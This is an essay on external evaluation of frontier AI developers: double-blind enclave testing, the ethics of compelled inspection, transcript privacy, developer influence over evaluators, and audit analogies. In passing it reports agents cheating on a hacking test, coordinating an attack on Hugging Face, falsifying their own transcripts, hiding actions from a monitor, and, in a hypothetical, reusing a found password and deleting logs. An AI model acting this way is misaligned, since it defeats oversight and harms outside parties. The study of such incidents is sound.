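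7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed should receive them.

The sixth step lets the evaluator approve a program that she can't fully read, which encryption alone doesn't make possible. Parts of the program are hidden from her because the code that runs a frontier model is itself a trade secret. She doesn't need to know how those parts work if she knows that they can't leak her questions.

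The Google pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, asked it reserve questions from a safety benchmark called AILuminate, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed these questions before. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then sent Google a confidential report. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. MINT Research notes that nobody has published a score, so the pilot gives the public evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

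This was a large advance on a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the software, with UK AISI and Anthropic. The earlier demonstration used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked much.

The pilot still fell short of the design. Google could not easily rebuild its model from openly available components, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Google also owned the cloud that ran the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the report containing the fingerprint. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is true if the system worked as designed, but AVERI had to trust Google for part of the proof that it did. A later test could run on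 another company's cloud.

Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, and encryption added less than 5% to the computing overhead. The method does not yet support running a model across many chips, which the largest models would need. The enclave also can't prove by itself that the developer uploaded the same weights its customers or staff use.

The method suits a fixed set of questions, so once it works at full scale, a developer will have little excuse for refusing a fixed test on grounds of secrecy. It would be much less useful in METR's study of OpenAI's training run, where each finding can change what the researchers examine next. For open-ended investigations like this, both sides will have to rely on confidentiality agreements and controlled reading rooms for some time.

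### The case for the public

Most of the people whom a frontier model might harm have no contract with its developer and no say in whether an evaluator gets in. There is an argument that their interests can justify an inspection that the developer refuses:

1. People exposed to a grave risk have a claim against whoever exposes them to it.
2. The developer cannot settle that claim by giving its own permission.
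3. Nobody can obtain the individual consent of everyone exposed.
4. A public authority may therefore act for them, if necessary by inspecting a developer against its will.

Political philosophers often defend premises like the opening one with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that this principle reaches much further than most people suppose. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until somebody has made it, and the outcome depends partly on who decides. Leaving nobody out would therefore require including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

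Being affected by a decision also seems too weak a basis for a claim. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will affect all of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. She owes none of them marriage, so a refusal doesn't wrong them. People do have a right not to be killed or have their computers broken into, so the argument for inspection is much stronger if it starts from the risk of such serious wrongs.

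A right against every risk would still be absurd, because it would forbid driving. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) proposes that each person has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair social system that works to her advantage. A pedestrian is in some danger from cars, but she also benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and drivers have to pass a test and carry insurance. Whether frontier AI meets this standard depends partly on facts that only the developers have, such as how often their agents get out of control, and inspection is a way for others to learn them.

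Inspecting a company burdens it far less than banning its product would, so the evidence of danger doesn't need to be as strong. This matters if, as a sceptic may argue, the grave risks are speculative. METR's report on the four companies was partly reassuring, but METR could write it only because the companies gave it access, and they have built more capable models since.

The premise about permission is the easiest to accept. A factory owner who lets an engineer inspect his boiler has not obtained his neighbours' agreement to live next to it, and he may keep the engineer away from whatever worries them most. When three outsiders investigated the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, according to MINT Research. OpenAI's account described rising rates of complex cheating during a training run, followed by training that reinforced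 the behaviour, but the investigators could not tell the public whether that account was complete.

People endangered by a company don't automatically have a right to inspect it. Usually they have to wait for an accident and then sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) explains that this works badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, when the company may escape being sued, and when regulators know more about the danger than the company does. The first two conditions plausibly hold for the worst AI accidents. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and victims may struggle to trace an attack by AI agents to the company that ran them. The third condition doesn't hold, because developers know much more about their models than any regulator does. That counts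 against inspection, though an inspection would narrow the gap. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports compulsory inspection for very large or untraceable harms. Lawsuits are probably enough for smaller, traceable harms, such as bad tax advice from a chatbot.

Individual consent fails because nobody could ask billions of people. More fundamentally, even a developer that asked everyone couldn't exempt those who refused, because the risk that a model escapes human control is a risk to everyone. Hansson made this point about shared risks in general in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). Unlike a patient who refuses an operation, anyone who could refuse a shared risk would be deciding for the whole population.

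Requiring consent from every affected person would stop developers, who cannot get it, but it would also rule out power stations and new medicines. Hundreds of millions of people use a developer's products, but that does not mean they have consented to the risk. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to an experiment with its successor, and others who face the same risk have never used one. If consent can't come from each person, the decision has to come from a procedure that people have reason to accept, such as legislation that their representatives can change.

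The remaining premise, that a public authority may act for everyone exposed, is the most doubtful of the four. ITPro reports that the incidents companies disclosed after the Hugging Face breach included the hacking of an Australian government website, and Australians do not vote for California's attorney general. Delaware's attorney general formally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, "all of humanity", but only Delaware's voters can remove her. A government may also have its own interests, such as keeping its country's developers ahead or using a model's hacking skills itself.

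These are serious reasons to limit the authority's powers, but weaker reasons to leave the decision with the developer, which represents the public even less and profits from the activity. A legislature could forbid inspectors to use what they learn for other purposes, let a court review their orders, and require inspectors to warn foreign governments of dangers to their citizens. With these limits, the argument supports a power to investigate grave risks, without the developer's consent if necessary. The developer would keep its right to a hearing and to protection for its secrets. The argument does not give members of the public a right to read the records themselves.

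### Reading a customer's transcript

The inspector may also come across material about people who have nothing to do with the risk. Suppose a group of clinics in Ireland uses an American developer's coding agent to repair its booking system. A patient complains that her appointment reminders are going to her former husband's address, and an engineer at the clinics pastes her message into the agent's instructions. The agent has no permission to change addresses, but it finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it, and deletes the log entry that recorded this. The developer's monitor flags the run, and an employee adds a note saying he has seen this before. An evaluator then asks to read the transcript.

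The patient, the clinics, the employee, the company that owns the servers and the Irish state all have something at stake. Any of them might be owed a veto, which would let them keep the evaluator out. A right to notice is weaker, but it would let the clinics change the password. Other possible protections are safeguards, which restrict what the evaluator can see or how they can use it, and a hearing, where someone neutral considers an objection while there is still time to act on it.

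The evaluator needs the order of events, the model's reasoning and the limits of its permission, but not the patient's name. The developer can replace each name, address and password with a label, using the same label throughout so that she can still see that the agent used the password from the old file. Careless redaction would destroy this evidence, so somebody other than the developer should be able to compare the edited transcript with the original.

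To learn how often agents do this, she would have to search many transcripts, but she can do that without reading them. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations each. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The researchers received only aggregate findings, never the raw transcripts.

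That pilot is a limited model for inspection because totals can conceal a rare and serious case, and a search finds only what somebody thought to look for. It also covered only individual consumers, not business customers, who probably give agents some of their most consequential work. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic excludes customer data too. This protects customers, but it would keep METR from reading about the password at the clinics. Evaluators can often avoid the problem by studying transcripts of runs that involved no customer, such as the roughly 1,300 the investigators used to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents had communicated before the attack on Hugging Face.

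The patient has the strongest interest in secrecy and the least control. She may not even know that the clinics use an AI agent. If the inspection is voluntary, the developer cannot waive her privacy for her, so the evaluator should see an edited transcript or get her consent. If a law compels the inspection, the people mentioned in the records should not each have a veto, because a criminal who had used the agent to break into a bank could then withhold his records, and the rest would give a false picture. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a legal obligation can be a lawful basis for using personal data without consent, although health data like hers gets extra protection. In either case, she should have strict safeguards, and nobody should publish anything that identifies her without her consent.

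Whether the clinics can block disclosure also depends on whether the inspection is voluntary. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data for a customer must follow the customer's documented instructions unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. In that case, the company must tell the customer about the requirement before processing the data, unless the law forbids it. So the clinics could normally stop the developer from showing their patients' data to an invited evaluator, but if EU or member-state law compelled the disclosure, they would usually be entitled only to notice. An American order would not qualify for this exception.

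This division is sensible. If customers could also veto compelled inspections, a developer could write the veto into its standard contract and then cite it to refuse the inspection. The clinics should have a hearing if the evaluator wants something valuable that belongs to them, such as software they sell to other clinics.

The employee's note may be the most useful line in the transcript, and the evaluator will want to ask him what he saw before. The note belongs to his employer's work records, so he has no good claim to keep it from her, but she should not read about his sick leave in the same files. His employer can allow her to approach him for an interview, but that doesn't mean he has agreed to talk. In a voluntary inspection he should be free to decline, and a law that compelled him to answer should let him bring a lawyer.

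An employee may want to talk to evaluators without his employer knowing. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, NPR reports, evaluators contacted by an employee who is not on a pre-approved list must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The rule protects company secrets, but an employee with a complaint about his manager may reasonably keep quiet, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over information sharing. At Anthropic, Infobae reports, staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for certain excluded categories. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would serve both evaluators and employees, provided that employees know beforehand what the evaluators might have to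 repeat.

The company that owns the servers (the host) has little at stake when an evaluator reads one transcript. If the developer encrypts its records properly, the host can't read them and has no reason to object. But the host could refuse to let a private evaluator enter its building or attach equipment to its machines, because the developer can't give permission on its behalf. A law compelling inspection would therefore have to cover hosts as well as developers.

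A host has more reason to worry about tests of what agents can do. In the UK AISI and Irregular incidents of July 2026, the owners of the outside systems that the models reached had not consented. OpenAI says UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. An evaluator can't ask permission from every website a model might attack by mistake, so she owes the owners strong containment and a quick warning if it fails. She can ask the host of the test, and she should explain beforehand what could go wrong and let the host refuse.

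Whether Ireland must consent depends on who is inspecting and from where. A private evaluator who reads the edited transcript in San Francisco doesn't need Ireland's permission, though the GDPR restricts the transfer of personal data out of the EU. An American official who wanted to enter a data centre in Dublin would need it, because international law generally bars one state from exercising official power on another's territory without consent. She could instead seek the data from within the United States under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets investigators with a warrant obtain data from certain communications and cloud companies even if it is stored abroad. An AI developer might dispute whether the act covers it, and the GDPR restricts compliance with foreign orders that do not rest on an international agreement. The developer could then face a penalty from one government for handing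 over the transcript and from another for withholding it, and consent from the patient and the clinics would not resolve that conflict.

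## How can an inspected company influence its inspector?

Even after everyone whose permission matters has given it, the developer usually keeps considerable influence over what an evaluator finds and what the public hears about it. It rarely needs to bribe or threaten anyone, because it can choose an evaluator who specialises in something else, agree only to a narrow question, or leave her unsure whether it will invite her back.

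### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence. A company can benefit from the choice even if it picks honest, competent evaluators, because evaluators specialise, and whoever picks them largely decides which problems they will look for. Even thezvi, a critic, calls the four organisations that OpenAI picked in November credible partners. But all four mainly study AI models, and OpenAI did not add a firm whose main business is checking whether companies obey their own rules.

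A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer control who tests the model. On its website, METR labels most of its evaluations "Partnership", including those of OpenAI and Anthropic models, but it labels those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". Anyone can download DeepSeek and Qwen, so METR didn't need the developers' permission to test them, but it could not question their staff or read their training records.

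A more familiar problem is that the company may pay its inspector. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, while the nonprofits it was negotiating with would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and a report that embarrassed Anthropic could put that business at risk. In their public letter in September, the researchers objected to this kind of tie.

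Nobody has shown that Accenture softened a finding, and it has a reason not to, because it sells advice to many other companies and a cover-up would damage its reputation. Marc Warner, who runs Accenture's AI business Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. But reputation is a weaker deterrent when outsiders can't tell a lenient report from an accurate one, and they often can't when the inspection is confidential.

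METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for model use. It used about $400,000 worth of these tokens in six days of investigating the Hugging Face breach. Free tokens are less of an inducement than a fee because METR can't pay salaries with them. They still make METR somewhat dependent on the developers, since few nonprofits could afford to buy that many tokens for every investigation.

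### Setting the scope

In 2025 OpenAI described its outside testing as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to assess a particular ability. But evaluators who are completely free to choose their methods can still be unable to investigate the most important question. According to UA.News, Apollo's access in its pilot covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. If a model sabotaged something a week before one of those periods began, Apollo could honestly report that it had found no sabotage, and a reader who remembered only that conclusion would have a false impression of the company.

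A limited scope can also protect an evaluator. A small team with four months can't examine everything, and a precise question keeps a company from overwhelming it with irrelevant files. But the evaluator needs to be able to widen the question when the evidence points elsewhere. METR can do this within the one training run it is examining, but if it suspects that the same behaviour occurs in another part of the company, it needs OpenAI's permission to look there.

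### Approving the team and the interviews

OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team for several of the pilots, according to Mother Jones. Some vetting is reasonable, since these people will see the company's secrets. But a company that doesn't have to give reasons could reject a researcher because she had criticised it. The public would probably never hear about her exclusion, particularly if the evaluator anticipated the objection and didn't propose her.

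Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators also discussed having employees observe the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make leaks less likely. But an engineer may not admit a mistake to an evaluator while a colleague is listening, and the observers would learn which problems the evaluators suspected. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would also require more of them, when they are already scarce, and the same person could no longer compare how two companies handle the same problem.

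OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. A company could use this selection to influence interviews without coaching anyone, for example by offering the people who designed a safety procedure and leaving out those who routinely work around it. Von Arx, who runs Nightingale and has criticized the pilots, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but an evaluator may not know which employees to suggest.

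Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo needs more than an employee's word before it can publish her claim. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks in August. Apollo must either verify this independently, for example from logs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

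This rule is reasonable because the engineer may have misremembered, or mistaken a planned upgrade for an outage. An attestation is also stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, because OpenAI has to stand behind it and a false one could be used against the company in a lawsuit like California's. But employees' accounts are most valuable when nobody kept a record, and in those cases OpenAI can keep the account out of the report. Apollo could still write that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring, but that would worry readers much less than the engineer's account.

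### Controlling publication

In September, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control because they were worried about trade secrets. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

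Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

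Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who may have had their own interests in the negotiations, but the companies confirmed part of the problem in their replies. A new evaluator at Anthropic needs the company's approval for its work while the company is deciding whether it likes the evaluator. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could approve the reports of a firm it also pays.

OpenAI has made exceptions to its standard practice. In June, METR (2026) noted at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. In October, when METR and Redwood Research published their summary of the attack on OpenAI's monitoring system, they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to Channel NewsAsia. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

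Apollo's terms from November are better. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, the redactions can remove the evidence behind a conclusion. If Apollo concluded that a model was dangerous and OpenAI denied it, readers might not have the evidence to judge who was right.

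Edits are harder to detect than redactions, because evaluators can mark where a company removed a number but don't mark where it persuaded them to write "some" instead of "many". METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit METR's September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, and that METR had approved the final text.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes METR's dealings with OpenAI almost day by day. In July, OpenAI had run a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. Some tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used a shared software store as a message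 board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed earlier for investigating such incidents. The seventh, which METR added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was worth asking, given the impossible tasks, but an answer of yes would also make the models look less at fault. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

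The investigators started that evening and had until 10 p.m. on 31 July. OpenAI first gave them about 80 selected transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied roughly 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million of the board's entries, but the complete board arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators stated that they could not draw confident conclusions.

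OpenAI invited the inspectors back. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to proceed without those data if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose this option, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything.

On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI later repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

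OpenAI had picked those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That is a natural way to collect evidence about an attack, and nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI meant to hide the rest. But the investigators had to warn in their second draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then offered a fuller set, and on 15 and 16 August it gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found through a simple search for agents that used the board. The investigators traced another 100 random messages and linked all but one to an agent in the larger set, though a few of the links were only probable.

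The new material changed the findings. On the third visit the investigators learned that agents had managed to falsify parts of their own transcripts, replacing the command they had run with a different one. This happened in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. The investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have been less accurate and would not have mentioned the successful falsification.

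The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems as freely as an employee could, and had to request each dataset. They could not query the unreleased model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

The investigators delegated much of their reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had supplied both the evidence and the main tool for analysing it. The investigators used the model because OpenAI provided it for free at very high speeds, but another developer's model would have been a useful check.

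OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report quoted the models' raw reasoning more than a hundred times, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty direct quotations, so others were paraphrased. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of method to protect its intellectual property. After several rounds of comments and redactions, METR published the report on 26 August. OpenAI simultaneously published its own account, which the investigators had not seen beforehand. According to the report's front page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

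OpenAI deserves credit for much of this access. Its staff answered questions during a crisis, and it gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It could have ended the visits after the second day, but it arranged a third visit to address limitations the investigators had described in their draft. This suggests that their best means of getting more data was their freedom to tell readers what was missing.

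### Deciding whether to invite the evaluator back

The investigators explain in a footnote to the report that METR relies on good working relationships with companies. While writing, they knew that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents. This affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although they stand by its substantive claims and conclusions.

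The worry is partly about the public interest. If a company that invites investigators gets worse headlines than one that keeps quiet, other companies will keep quiet and the public will learn less. An evaluator who ignored this might write one harsher report and never get to write another. But readers can't tell which passages the worry changed or by how much. The worry also gave OpenAI influence without anyone there having to ask for gentler wording, because the authors already knew that developers would decide whether to invite outsiders after the next incident.

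Other evaluators probably feel this pressure too, though few admit it as METR has. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so. OpenAI's November pilots create the same pressure, because METR and Transluce both hope to do second assessments and OpenAI has not yet settled the details.

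### The dismissal of three researchers

An evaluator also depends on employees willing to help her, and the company can fire them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers who later criticised its November terms. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

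Korbak says OpenAI gave him one reason for firing him, which was the way he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni gave a similar account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied having shared any. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*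 (2026).

OpenAI denies that it punished the three safety researchers it fired for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It says its investigation found that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also claims that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and was still committed to bringing in third-party evaluators.

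The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI has not described what the researchers did, perhaps for legal reasons, and the researchers can't disprove an unspecified accusation. thezvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but most of them were judging OpenAI by its record and did not know the facts of the dismissals.

The dismissals could make employees more cautious with evaluators in either case. Wang wrote that OpenAI's remaining staff would conclude that they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups. Even if the three broke a clear rule, their colleagues don't know which conversations or documents were the problem, so cautious ones will say less.

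Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the four evaluators it announced in November, though with a narrower study than METR had wanted.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these cases shows what the same evaluators would have reported if the company had had less influence over them. The best evidence on that question comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting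 Firms*, 2013).

They made four changes for the treated plants:

- The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also arranged check measurements at plants under the ordinary system, so they could compare what both groups of auditors reported with the true levels of pollution.

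Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but the checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the reported readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing numbers that would pass.

Auditors of the treated plants were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully at the treated ones, so the treatment did more than replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

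The treated plants also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The worst polluters made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Since the researchers made several changes together, the experiment does not separate the effects of the central fund, the threat of a second measurement, and taking away the plant's choice of auditor.

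### Factory audits

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. They found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Auditors also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

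The study was observational, so part of the pattern may have other causes. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose customers pay, and the analysis could adjust only for differences that appeared in the data. But the result on payment agrees with the one from Gujarat, and the study covers far more auditors, across many countries. It also suggests that an inspector's independence depends on more than money, since a returning auditor may have come to like the managers or grown used to the factory's problems.

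### How far this applies to AI

Anthropic both chooses and pays Accenture, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. METR refuses fees, but a developer still decides whether to let it in. The same auditors reported differently in the two halves of the Gujarat experiment, which is a reason not to rely on an evaluator's good character, since people who are honest under one arrangement may be less honest under another.

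Falsification on the scale seen in Gujarat is less likely in AI. The pollution auditors sold a routine certificate that few people outside the regulator would read. AI evaluators publish under their own names for specialists, and many took the job because they fear what AI could do. An evaluator caught inventing a result would probably lose her career. She could more easily choose a mild word or leave a suspicion out of the summary, and the METR footnote concerns judgment calls of roughly this kind.

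Such choices would be harder to catch than a false pollution reading. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but no instrument can measure how worried people should be about an agent that falsified its transcript, and two honest evaluators could disagree. Narrower facts are easier to check, as when OpenAI and METR each estimated how much of the activity their transcripts covered.

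Honest reports might also change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed that of polluting plants in Gujarat. The regulator there could punish a plant when an accurate report showed a serious violation. Most AI evaluators report to the public and the developer, and neither has to act on the findings.

Short and colleagues' result on returning auditors creates a dilemma for embedded evaluation. An evaluator who spends four months in an office gets to know the people she is assessing and may become reluctant to embarrass them, but she also needs time to understand a complicated system. METR's investigators did much better work on their third visit than on their first, mainly because they had better data, but also because they had learned how to trace messages and reconstruct the timing of events. Replacing them after each visit would have lost that knowledge.

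### When the company should have a say

Some of a company's influence improves the report. Its staff know the systems and can catch mistakes that would otherwise mislead the public. When the investigators could trace only three of their 15 messages about the attack, OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It also looked up exact times for 20 of the agents' actions, which let the investigators confirm that their own estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. An evaluator who refused to show the company a draft would publish more errors, and the company could then use them to discredit her sound findings.

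This is a good argument for letting the company comment on facts, but a weaker one for letting it comment on emphasis and tone. METR took both kinds of comment into account in its report on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI knows better than METR when a log entry was written, but it has no special expertise in judging how alarming a report on its own failure should sound.

The company can also fairly ask that the report leave out secrets its readers don't need. An evaluator who comes across a valuable training method while looking for signs of deception has no reason to publish it, and if evaluators published such methods, developers would stop letting them in. The public loses little from a redaction that removes the method and leaves the finding intact, as long as the evaluator can say that something was removed.

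Sometimes a company needs time to fix a flaw before the public hears about it. METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitor. If the two groups had published instructions immediately, a hostile user could have tried them, and an agent with internet access might have found them itself. Security researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Without a deadline, the company could delay both the repair and the embarrassing publication indefinitely. A company can't justify the same delay for a finding that its managers ignored a warning, because an attacker couldn't exploit that finding.

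## What can keep an inspector independent?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators each published conditions for outside inspection in 2026. Anthropic published its conditions in June, as a proposed law. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), followed on 18 September. Its more than 100 signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also staff of METR and Transluce, which stood to do some of the inspecting. OpenAI published its principles on 22 September.

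### Where the conditions agree and conflict

The letter and OpenAI's principles both concern evaluators a developer invites, so their clauses are easy to compare. The OpenAI column below draws on Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

| Point | Open letter | OpenAI's principles |
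|---|---|---|
| Subjects | AI systems, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment, oversight and safeguards | Safety cases, safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment incidents |
| Scope | Risk assessment across a range of priority areas | Requests that both sides define and agree on |
| Access | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Proportionate, within legal, security and intellectual property limits |
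| Independence | No ownership or control by frontier developers, no other significant business with them, no reward that depends on findings | Competent and independent evaluators |
| Number of evaluators | Several, who may publish their disagreements | Several, who take different parts according to expertise |
| Publication | Evaluator has full editorial control, subject to time-limited redactions on five grounds | Developer gets time to fix problems first and may request redactions |

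Both sides accept redactions, and the letter's five grounds for redaction include intellectual property, so a developer could remove a lot even under the evaluators' terms. The letter's signatories want a time limit on the process, but they don't say who would decide whether a disputed sentence contains a secret.

The two documents conflict most over access. If access only has to be proportionate, the company can decide that answering an evaluator's question isn't worth the risk. Employee-equivalent access gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but it exposes more secrets.

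OpenAI's September document covered more subjects for inspection than the pilots it announced in November. It included checking whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case, a company's structured argument that it manages a risk adequately. That would be a check on OpenAI's own compliance, which thezvi found missing from all four pilots.

Anthropic's proposal differs in that it would bind developers by law. As Amodei describes it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release.

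The proposal also provides for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. The letter's signatories instead want companies to choose evaluators who meet certain standards, which they hope someone will eventually enforce. But the letter covers incidents and company practices that the proposal's tests for four risks could miss. The two would work better together, since an assigned evaluator with poor access can't find much.

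### Assigning and paying the evaluator

Concern about companies choosing their own evaluators predates embedding. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) describes a letter that asked companies to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications for access.

Assignment goes further by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. An outside body keeps a list of qualified evaluators for each type of risk. Before an inspection, it removes anyone with a conflict of interest and draws one of the rest at random. Evaluators can't win their next job by pleasing the developer, so they have one less reason to soften their reports. However, the developer has to admit people it would not have chosen, and some of them will know its systems less well than the evaluators it has worked with for years.

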